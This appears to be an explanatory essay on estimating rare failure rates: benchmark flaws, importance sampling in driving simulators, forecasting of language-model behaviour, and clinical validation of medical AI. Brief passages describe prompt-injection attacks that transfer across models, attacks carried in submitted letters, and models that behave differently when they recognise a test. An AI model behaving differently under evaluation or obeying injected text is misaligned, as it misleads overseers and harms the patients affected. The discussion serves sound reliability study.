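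In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The company had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 problems that one of its models often failed. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests rejected working fixes for lacking details that the problem statement never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every sound problem and no flawed one would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

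OpenAI also found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the company judged almost impossible. The problems come from public code, and their solutions had ended up in training data. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some solutions or problem descriptions word for word. The evaluation organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and, in its *SWE-bench Verified*, runs only the 484 problems it could validate on its own machines.

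OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review followed by human judgement marked 27.4% of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a panel of engineers marked 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Leading models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks were broken, the best model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least about 10% of the whole set.

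The February audit covered only problems that a model often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong answers. In the later audit, the engineers judged that 9.4% of the tasks had tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass, while the automated review's figure was 4.1%. Lax tests are more dangerous for a safety claim than unfairly strict ones because they make a system look better than it is, which gives nobody a reason to investigate. Developers have a reason to complain about strict tests, since these make their systems look worse.

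If the developer's answer key for the hospital's 1,000 orders were wrong as often as SWE-bench Verified's, about 160 of the orders would have a wrong or unreasonable expected answer. An assistant that passed all 1,000 would probably have learned the key's mistakes in training, so a few well-documented disagreements with the key would be more reassuring than a perfect score. An outsider's questions need the same checking, though she can keep them out of the training data. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, and a correct answer key does not prevent that.

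### How often anyone attacks

Developers can reply that these experiments measure the worst case, because real users don't spend a month competing for prizes to break a system. Dziemian and colleagues agree in part. Their participants could see the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers seldom have. They therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single message, not an estimate of how often attacks occur. However, a more skilled attacker could succeed more often than the average participant, so the rates could also understate the models' vulnerability.

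The weighted sum for the error rate includes attacks as one kind of demand, weighted by the share of real orders that attackers write. Suppose that only doctors who have logged in can send orders to the assistant, and that one order in 100,000 is an attack, or two a year. If attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time, as they did against the weakest model in the competition, one would get through about every six years. Even if both succeeded every year, they would cause only two wrong orders a year, while 1,000 random tests without an error cannot rule out 600. The hospital would do better to spend its money on testing ordinary orders.

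The reply therefore holds when few people can reach the system, each attempt has some downside for them, and a single success does limited damage. The hospital can create some of these conditions itself, for instance by logging who sends each order and blocking an account after a few suspicious orders.

The reply fails once strangers can send the assistant text. If it also reads referral letters, someone could submit 1,000 different versions of a letter. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of working, at least one would almost certainly succeed. A method that works can also work in other scenarios and on other models. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who learns of a weakness will use it more often, so attacks may become common next year even if last year's records show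 almost none. The hospital therefore cannot treat the weight of attacks in the sum as fixed for such a system, and it needs to limit what a successful attack can do.

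## Estimating rare failures by simulation

DeepEST favours inputs likely to fail, and it can correct its estimate for this because it knows the probability of picking each one. A tester who samples cases at random, with probabilities she chooses, can use the same correction even when dangerous cases come up thousands of times as often as in real use. Testers usually do this in a simulator of the road or the sky, because there they control the probability of every event and simulated crashes hurt nobody.

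### Correcting for a loaded lottery

As before, p(d) is the share of real use that demand d makes up, and f(d) is 1 if the system fails on d and 0 if it does not. Let q(d) be the probability that the tester's lottery draws d. (For quantities that vary continuously, such as speed, p and q are densities, or probabilities per unit of speed.) After n draws, d₁ to dₙ, the tester calculates

error rate ≈ (1/n) Σ f(dᵢ) · p(dᵢ)/q(dᵢ).

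Statisticians call this importance sampling. Each failure has weight p/q, so if the lottery draws a case 1,000 times as often as it occurs in real use, a failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average because the lottery draws d with probability q(d), which cancels the q in the weight and leaves Σ p(d) · f(d), the error rate. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) derives the estimator this way for automated cars.

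The relative error of an estimated failure rate is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed, so estimating a rare failure rate to within 10% takes about 100 failures. If a system fails once in a million runs, ordinary sampling needs about 100 million runs to produce that many. By the same arithmetic, *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that measuring a rate of one in 1,000 to within 1% takes 10 million runs.

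Suppose the tester changes the sampling probabilities so that the system fails in one run out of ten and every failure has nearly the same weight, about 1/100,000. The relative error after n runs is √(0.9/(0.1 · n)), or √(9/n), which reaches 10% at 900 runs. She would expect about 90 failures in those runs. Dividing 90 by 900 and multiplying by 1/100,000 recovers the original failure rate of one in a million.

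An ideal simulation would sample only failures, each in proportion to how often it occurs in real use. Each run's weight, its probability in real use divided by its probability in the simulation, would then equal the error rate, so a single run would give the exact answer. Building such a simulation would require already knowing all the failures, so testers approximate it. Recording how close each run came to failing helps. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) replaces pass or fail with the shortest time to collision during a drive, which separates a near miss from an uneventful trip and shows which conditions to sample more often.

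The correction also requires p, the frequency in real use. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend accelerating tests of AI agents by corrupting their memory, making their tools fail and planting instructions, to see how the system degrades and whether its monitors detect the faults. If nobody knows how often an agent's memory becomes corrupted in service, a tester can't convert the failures in such a test into a real-world failure rate.

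### Failures the lottery never draws

The cancellation works only if q is above zero wherever the system can fail in real use. Suppose the one-in-a-million rate consists of 0.6 crashes per million from cars cutting in and 0.4 per million from pedestrians stepping out. If the tester samples from a q that produces many crashes from cutting in but never a pedestrian, her estimate settles at 0.6 per million. After 900 runs its margin of error is 10%, and more runs narrow that margin without moving the estimate closer to the true rate.

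Drawing the missing kind of crash only occasionally does not help much. If the lottery produces a pedestrian crash once in 10,000 runs, each one has a weight of 0.004. About 91% of the time, a test of 900 runs will contain none, and the tester will again report 0.6 per million. Most of the remaining tests will contain one, which raises her estimate to about 5 per million. The average over many such tests is correct, but a single test will most likely give a rate 40% too low, and nothing in the results will reveal the error.

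As a safeguard, a tester can draw half the runs from the real operational profile. But by the 3/n rule, 450 such runs without an unexpected failure rule out only rates above 0.67% for failures that the other, deliberately biased half can't produce. Biased sampling therefore saves runs only on failures she already knows how to provoke, and she needs as many random tests as before for the others.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

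Adaptive stress testing is a way to find failures that a tester did not think of. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. A simulator moves the aircraft forward second by second, and a search program controls the chance events, here the pilots' own manoeuvres. The program scores each simulated encounter in three parts:

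- a reward if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, which counts as a near mid-air collision;
- otherwise, a penalty equal to the closest distance between them;
- at every step, the logarithm of the probability of the manoeuvre it chose.

The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole encounter, so the most probable path to a near collision scores highest. Without them, the search would keep finding encounters in which the pilots swerve into each other at the last moment, which no system could prevent.

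The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. Plain random simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. In several of the three-aircraft near collisions, all the aircraft received the same instruction to climb and closed in on each other at the same height. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it. Many of the two-aircraft near collisions required a pilot to fly against the instruction at first or to dive suddenly.

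Lee and colleagues started from encounters likely to go wrong and then steered them toward near collisions, so the 18% is not a collision rate. The probability of the path found doesn't give a rate either, because countless similar paths may also end in a near collision. The rates for this system came from plain simulation of nearly 6 million encounters, in which a later prototype had near collisions in about 1.7 out of 10,000, against 2.2 for the system it was to replace. Lee and colleagues note that if the search finds nothing, it remains uncertain whether a near collision was possible. Testers can still use the failures it finds to decide which events to make more likely in a random simulation.

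### A lottery that a network learns

Simulated driving is hard to reweight because each trip contains hundreds of small decisions by other drivers. The trip's weight is the product of p/q over all of them, where p is the probability of a decision in real traffic and q is its probability in the simulation. If p/q differed from 1 by 10% for each of 100 decisions, the weight could range from 0.00003 to 14,000. A few trips with huge weights would then dominate the estimate.

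Feng, Sun and colleagues avoid this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). The other cars in their simulator behave like recorded real drivers nearly all the time, so most of the ratios in the product are exactly one. At selected moments, a neural network chooses the probability that one car makes a dangerous move. If real drivers make that move at that moment once in 10,000 times and the simulated car makes it once in ten, a resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

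Training the network was difficult because almost nothing in ordinary traffic affects whether a crash occurs. Feng and colleagues removed the time steps in which the other cars' actions made almost no difference and trained on the rest. In one trial, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network improved when trained on the remaining data, after making no progress on the full set.

Feng and colleagues also ran into the missing-failure problem. Their training score penalised each simulated crash according to its weights, because heavy weights make the estimate erratic, and gave zero to a trip without a crash. A network that learned from its own trips could therefore improve its score by avoiding the kinds of crash that were hard to estimate. When they trained a network this way, it underestimated the crash rate. They corrected this by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed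 rule that made a dangerous move 1% of the time and otherwise followed normal traffic.

To check the result, they ran the same simulated car through 234 million ordinary trips of 400 metres and 3.15 million loaded ones. It crashed in 0.32% of the loaded trips and 0.000016% of the ordinary ones. After weighting, the two sets matched in overall crash rate, types of crash and speed differences at impact, within the precision of the tests. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million ordinary trips or, on average, about 91,000 loaded ones, a speed-up of about 2,100-fold. On trips of 25 kilometres, which are more likely to include a crash, the speed-up was 940-fold.

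This is a much better check than most such methods get, but 234 million trips at that crash rate contain only about 37 crashes, enough to confirm the total to within roughly 30%. A type of crash that makes up one in 20 would have appeared about twice, so a biased sampling scheme that missed that type entirely could still have passed the check.

The paper's largest speed-up, about 100,000-fold, comes from tests of a real car driving among virtual vehicles on two tracks. The crash estimates reached the required precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. Feng and colleagues calculated that ordinary traffic would need 25 million and 21 million runs, too many to drive for comparison. They also used a simpler model of the other drivers to make the track tests manageable.

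### Forecasting from the worst answers so far

Nobody has a simulator of language model users comparable to a traffic simulator. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from a small test to a much larger number of uses. A language model can answer the same input differently each time, so every input has some probability of producing a given bad output, called its elicitation probability. An input that passes a single trial may have an elicitation probability of one in a million or one in ten. By measuring this probability, a tester learns something even from inputs that never fail during the test.

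Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability P into a score, −ln(−ln P), and take the ten highest scores in the test. They assume that, in the far tail, the logarithm of the share of inputs above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to those ten points and extend it to estimate the score that, for example, one input in 100,000 would exceed. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maxima, supports this assumption for tails of the Gumbel type, one of three possible types.

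In a hypothetical example, a hospital's assistant is tested on drug orders. Among 100 orders, the one most likely to get a wrong answer has a 10⁻⁶ probability of getting one. Among 1,000 orders, that probability is 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk in size by a third. A straight-line extrapolation shrinks it by another third with every further tenfold increase in orders, which gives a probability of about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 orders and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. If the assistant answered each of the 1,000 test orders once, it would almost certainly pass them all.

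Most of the experiments used requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 requests. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest probability of getting the dangerous information with any one of 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast probability was wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. It was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. It was too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues also tested whether different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability in that test were off by 0.05 on average.

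To save computing, the main experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a tester can calculate without sampling any answers, although a model can give the same information in many other words. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled answers repeatedly and counted the useful ones. Its errors were smaller, with forecasts typically within a factor of 1.5. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which made the models.

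The largest extrapolation they tested was about 1,000-fold. They think the line would extend to billions of uses but haven't checked it at that scale. They drew the test and the simulated deployment from the same pool of machine-written requests, so the results do not cover users who change their behaviour or attackers who learn from refusals.

The straight line is the less reliable assumption when failures appear abruptly. Suppose the assistant always misreads one drug that appears in one order out of 50,000 and handles every other order well. A sample of 1,000 orders will probably not include that drug, so the ten worst scores will not reveal the problem. The forecast can warn of failures that get gradually more likely from one input to the next, but it misses sudden ones, just as the loaded lottery missed the pedestrians.

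### Whether the simulator resembles the world

The simulated rates above estimate how often failures occur in a simulator, which may differ from how often they occur in real use. Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased because, on average, it matches the rate from ordinary runs of the same simulator. They argue that the ordinary runs represent real traffic because they built the simulated traffic from recordings of real drivers.

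The error can lie in p, if simulated drivers cut in front of the car half as often as real ones, or in f, if the car behaves differently in simulation than it would on a road. When crashes are very rare, a small omission can matter more than everything the simulator includes. Suppose the causes in the simulator produce one crash per million trips, but the simulator omits low sun, which blinds the camera and causes a crash once in 100,000 trips. The true rate is then 11 per million, but the simulator would give one per million however many trips the tester runs.

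Differences between a simulator and the road can hide real failures or produce failures that never occur on the road. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call the first result false confidence and the second false alarms. They cite experiments in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system, and others in which only some simulated failures recurred on a physical vehicle. Of the 235 studies of the problem they mapped, three quarters proposed ways to reduce the gap and 94% reported some kind of measurement or validation. But only 61 used more than one kind of measure, such as what the sensors see, how the vehicle moves and whether it crashes, and even those do not establish which differences change the result of a test. An image can look unrealistic to a person without affecting how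 the car drives, or look realistic and still affect it.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares matching tests in four settings, using a small model car with a camera and a depth sensor. The settings were pure simulation, a real car that received only simulated sensor data, a real car with virtual obstacles blended into its real sensor data, and a real car among real obstacles. The tests used indoor tracks, motion-capture cameras and two kinds of driving software.

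Pure simulation understated how much the real car's behaviour varied. Using a real car with simulated sensor data made the movement more realistic but did not remove the differences in what the car saw, which affected its behaviour more than the differences in movement did. The blended setting came closest to the real tests and was the only one that reproduced the real failures. The experiment used a model car in a room with two stationary obstacles, which is much simpler than motorway driving, and hundreds of tests are too few to check any rate near one in a million. The result is still relevant to Feng and colleagues' track tests, in which the car received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio instead of detecting them. Their crash rates therefore leave out the kind of perception errors that mattered most in the model-car experiment.

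Directly checking a simulated rate of one crash per million trips would take the millions of real trips that the simulation was supposed to replace. Engineers can compare the simulator with reality only on events common enough to observe, such as hard braking or near misses, and have to assume that it remains accurate for rarer ones. This assumption is more plausible when the rare crash is an extreme version of a common near miss than when it has a different cause, such as low sun.

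Regulators judge whether a simulator is suitable for a particular use. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles require a manufacturer that relies on simulation to show that its tools are credible by documenting what they can represent, how closely they reproduce physical tests, and whether they suit the claim. In its 2023 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, asks for more evidence when a decision depends more heavily on a computer model or when a wrong decision would do more harm. The guidance covers models based on physics or physiology, but not those learned purely from data.

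That exclusion matters because developers increasingly use machine learning to build their simulators too. A learned world model is a network trained on recordings to predict what the sensors will show next, given what the car does. Related methods rebuild a recorded street in three dimensions or turn a crude rendering into a lifelike picture. These reduce the visual differences that affected the model car, but the 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues counts the result as synthetic however real it looks, and says that real content does not by itself show that a car would behave the same way on the road. Recordings also contain very few crashes, so a learned simulator has the least data on the situations a safety test most needs. If the car's own software learned from the same recordings, the two may share the same gaps. Reweighting also requires the tester to know how likely each generated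 scene is in real traffic, and lifelike video does not supply that probability.

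## Clinical trials and validation at new hospitals

Medical researchers can avoid the differences between a simulator and the real world by testing a finished system on real patients. Independent teams have done this more in medicine than in any other field, often at hospitals where the developer had never worked. Their studies can be ordered by design, with each type removing an error that the previous one leaves in place.

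| Study | How it would work for the drug-order assistant | Error it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test | The developer tests it on orders held back from its own training data | Credit for memorised cases |
| External validation | Another hospital runs it on last year's orders | Credit for familiarity with the developer's patients, equipment and records |
| Prospective study | The hospital fixes the rules first, then tests it on every order as it arrives | Freedom to pick convenient cases or choose the pass mark afterwards |
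| Randomised trial | A lottery decides which doctors get the assistant, and researchers compare harm to their patients | Mistaking accurate output for benefit to patients |

The last step matters because a correct warning doesn't help if the doctor already knew or ignores it. But reaching a later step doesn't make up for a small sample. A randomised trial with 500 patients can't detect a harm that affects one in 10,000.

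Most research provides relatively weak evidence. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of 535 papers from 2015 to 2019, found that 98% used existing records and that the median paper covered 460 patients.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a response to infection that damages the patient's own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American maker of electronic health records, released a model that recalculates each patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when it is high. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it.

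In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on their own patients. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. The table combines figures from Habib (2021), a commentary on the study, the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, and Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

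| | Developer | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 405,000 patient encounters | 38,455 hospital stays |
| AUC | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Who counted as having sepsis | Patients billed for it | Patients who met criteria close to those of US health agencies |
| Timing | Sepsis began when a clinician acted on it | Scores from after a clinician had acted did not count |

At the alert threshold the Michigan team used, the model sent alerts for 18% of hospital stays and caught 33% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time. These patients made up 7% of all sepsis cases and were the only ones the alerts could have helped.

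Singh said that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently, and he did not accuse Epic of a faulty analysis. He said Epic had in effect built a model to predict the sepsis cases that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them. Hospitals want warnings about the cases their clinicians miss, and Epic's figures did not measure how well the model provided those warnings.

### How often performance falls, and why

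*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies that tested 86 image-reading algorithms on both the developer's data and outside data. Of the 86 algorithms, 70 (81%) performed worse on the outside data, 42 (49%) by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 21 (24%) by at least 0.10. The review found no study characteristic associated with the size of the drop, so a hospital can't tell from the published details which systems will do well on outside data.

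These shares cover only algorithms with published external tests, and Yu and colleagues warn of publication bias. The external datasets were also usually smaller than the developers' own, so chance accounts for some of the differences in both directions. Still, other reviews found a change in the same direction. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* reports a pooled sensitivity, the share of real cases a system detects, of 89% in internal tests and 83% in external ones.

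Patient mix is one reason a model's performance can differ between hospitals. Suppose an alert detects 60% of sepsis cases and does not go off for 90% of other patients. At a hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis, about 31% of its alerts will be right. At one where 2% do, only 11% will be, even though the model's error rates are the same at both. The kinds of cases can differ too. These models detect sepsis more easily in patients who arrive with an infection than in patients who develop sepsis during a complicated hospital stay.

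Equipment can also change a system's input. The maker of the eye-screening system IDx-DR later paired a new version with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture per eye instead of two, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the new study that followed, with patients at eight clinics.

In a clinical validation, the labels act as the test oracle, which determines whether a prediction counts as correct. Hospitals bill for sepsis in different ways, so a model trained on billing codes partly learns the billing practices of the hospitals in its training data. When another hospital labels sepsis by a different rule, the model's score falls even if its predictions are just as useful there.

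Leakage gives a model information about the right answers that will not help in real use. The same patient may appear in both the training and test data, or an input may reveal the answer. Epic's first model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, but doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect sepsis. Leakage inflates the developer's score, so the score drops at a new hospital even if the patients there are identical. It can also affect external tests, and Yu and colleagues advise caution when a system does better on outside data than on its developer's.

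### A trial that fixed its pass mark in advance

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. IDx-DR analyses four retinal photographs taken by a clinic's ordinary staff and decides, without a doctor's review, whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, report the study that led the FDA to authorise it. IDx-DR was the first diagnostic AI the FDA authorised for use without a clinician interpreting the images.

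The study enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics in 2017. IDx paid for it, and the researchers took several steps to keep the company from influencing the result. An outside firm locked the software before the first patient enrolled, kept the images and results in escrow, and did all maintenance. Expert photographers took a second, wider set of pictures of each patient, and three readers at a specialist centre graded them without seeing the system's answers. The researchers also set the statistical tests and pass marks before anyone saw a result.

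The system caught 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After the planned adjustments, sensitivity was 87.2%, above the target of 85%. Specificity, the share of people without more than mild disease whom the system cleared, was 90.7%, above the target of 82.5%.

Exceeding the 85% target does not guarantee that the true sensitivity is above 85%. The formal test required only that the data rule out a sensitivity of 75% or less. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial passed that test comfortably, but the true sensitivity could still be somewhat below 85%.

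Missing results can also make a system look more accurate than it is, and Abràmoff and colleagues report theirs in full. The specialist centre had no complete grading for 40 patients. If the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The system could not get usable pictures of another 33 patients, ten of whom had the disease. Counting those ten as misses would lower the unadjusted sensitivity from 87.4% to 83.2%, although a careful clinic would send such patients to a specialist anyway.

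Partway through, the study began to recruit people with high blood sugar because too few of the early participants had the disease. Simulations similarly oversample rare events. The protocol allowed for the change, the statistician who triggered it had not seen the results, and the specificity calculation corrected for it.

An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory test. Abràmoff and colleagues give three likely reasons for the drop of about ten percentage points. The clinic staff had only four hours of training, so their photographs were worse. The trial enrolled patients as they came. And the laboratory test had compared the system with experts who looked at the same narrow photographs, so any disease those photographs didn't show was not counted as a miss.

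### MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening

Unlike IDx-DR's trial, which measured whether the system's answers were right, the Swedish trial MASAI compared two ways of running a screening programme. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal practice. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10, and two radiologists read only those that scored 10, while one read the rest. The radiologists in this group also saw the software's findings. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that 53,043 women were enrolled in the AI group and 52,872 in the control group between April 2021 and December 2022.

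The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors then diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
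| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The non-inferiority trial aimed to show that the interval cancer rate with AI-supported mammography screening was not higher than with double reading by more than a margin fixed in advance, and it succeeded. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the interval cancer rates. They were 12% lower with AI, or about 82 women instead of 93, a difference that could be due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports the detection rates and a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading work.

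AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but prevented only about 0.2 interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed during the follow-up period without AI. They may be cancers caught years early or cancers that would never have caused harm, and finding either kind raises measured sensitivity. The expert panel favours the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds could help show which explanation is right, since catching cancers early should leave fewer to find in those rounds.

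The MASAI trial tested version 1.7 of the software and used its top score to decide which mammograms a second radiologist would read. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, on Norwegian mammograms, version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 to 93.5%. MASAI's rule would therefore work differently with the newer version. The two versions hardly differed for interval cancers.

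### Language models in clinics

Far fewer trials of this quality exist for language models. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, found 11 studies of any kind of AI decision support in real clinics, and only five measured patient outcomes.

The best evidence on language models comes from Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of primary care. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a panel of doctors' review of 1,469 records from 16 clinics in 2024. The model gave actively harmful advice in 115 records (7.8%), and in 67 of these the advice ended up in the final notes. In 118 records, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that was fully removed in the final version. The system therefore removed more risks than it added, though this comparison does not account for how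 serious each risk was.

A randomised trial followed in 2025 at 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a Nairobi company. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a language model that checked their notes and warned of possible mistakes. Over 14 days of follow-up, treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

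The lottery assigned officers, not patients, and the two groups of patients were spread unevenly over the clinics. One clinic supplied 585 patients without the model and 90 with it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction of the difference depends on the adjustment, so the data are weak evidence for benefit or harm. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

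Reviewers who read 2,000 records rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans higher in the group with the model. An earlier study of 40,000 visits in the same clinics had also linked an almost identical tool to fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. Patients may have benefited so little partly because clinicians often did not follow the advice. Of 1,000 serious warnings, an expert panel judged 918 to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but the clinicians followed only 195 of them fully. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial in which students found the right diagnosis for written cases 77.5% of the time with a language model and 32.4% without. The students had no queue of patients, and their task ended with the diagnosis.

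Thirty-three patients in the Kenyan trial were hospitalised or died, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the model. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound for such harm is about one patient in 1,560, or 128 in 200,000 visits. This bound assumes that the reviewers would have recognised every case and that patients' results were independent, although each officer treated about 90 of them. Agweyu and colleagues call the assistance safe in their summary, but warn in the discussion that the lack of a difference is not evidence that the two arms were equally safe. Detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

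### One hospital is one draw

Outside tests of the first version of the Epic model gave AUCs from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Neither Michigan's AUC of 0.63 nor Epic's 0.83 was the model's true figure.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can retrain on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. It performed better than the first version at all four, and its results agreed with or exceeded Epic's own range of 0.83 to 0.86 at three.

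| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which an alert catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Michigan had over 32,000 encounters, so its confidence interval for the AUC was narrow, from 0.81 to 0.83. The other three results all fall outside it. The interval accounts for chance variation in which patients came to Michigan, but adding more Michigan patients would not show how much hospitals differ.

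Estimating that requires treating each hospital as one observation. The four AUCs have a mean of 0.87 and a standard deviation s of 0.046. For k hospitals, the range that should contain the result at the next one, with 95% confidence, is

mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/k),

where t is 3.18 for four hospitals. This gives 0.71 up to the maximum of 1. A fifth hospital could therefore see anything from a mediocre model to an excellent one. The formula assumes that the four are a random sample of hospitals and that results follow a bell curve. Neither is quite true, because these are mostly large institutions whose own researchers did the study.

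The calculation for failure-free test runs also applies to hospitals. If a system performs acceptably at ten hospitals drawn at random, it could still, at 95% confidence, be unacceptable at up to 26% of all hospitals, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 hospitals without a failure. IDx-DR's trial found no significant difference between its ten clinics, but each clinic contributed only about 20 people with the disease, so the trial could have detected only a large difference.

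The AUC of the second Epic model also leaves out some sepsis cases. The model's scores are unreliable during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. They made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. An alert that catches 60% of the remaining cases at Michigan catches about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

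### Testing at every hospital

Some researchers conclude that no model should be called validated. Wong and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Van Calster and others, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, and advise every hospital that installs the Epic model to test it on its own patients. The case for local testing is strong. It measures the error rate under the hospital's own operational profile, which is the rate the hospital needs to know. Each hospital has to choose its own alert threshold anyway, because Emory's threshold of 37 would miss more cases at Michigan than Michigan's own threshold of 14. Each hospital also retrains the second version of the model, so there is no single model for a central study to approve. All four health systems in the study had retrained it, so Wong and colleagues can't say how it performs without retraining.

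A local test needs about 370 patients with sepsis to estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points. At the average sepsis rate in the four systems, that means more than 11,000 encounters. A large hospital sees that many in a few months, but a small rural one may need years. Testing a model that predicts something rarer than sepsis would take longer still.

Conditions also change, so supporters of local testing want monitoring to continue after installation. Suppose the hospital has a pharmacist check 100 random drug orders a month, and a software update raises the assistant's error rate from 0.1% to 1%. The next month's sample has a 63% chance of containing an error, and the chance of at least one error across three monthly samples is 95%. By then the assistant would have made about 500 errors. The hospital can't react to every error in the samples, because about one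 monthly sample in ten would contain one even if nothing had changed. Checks like these can catch a large rise in the error rate, but not a rare new failure.

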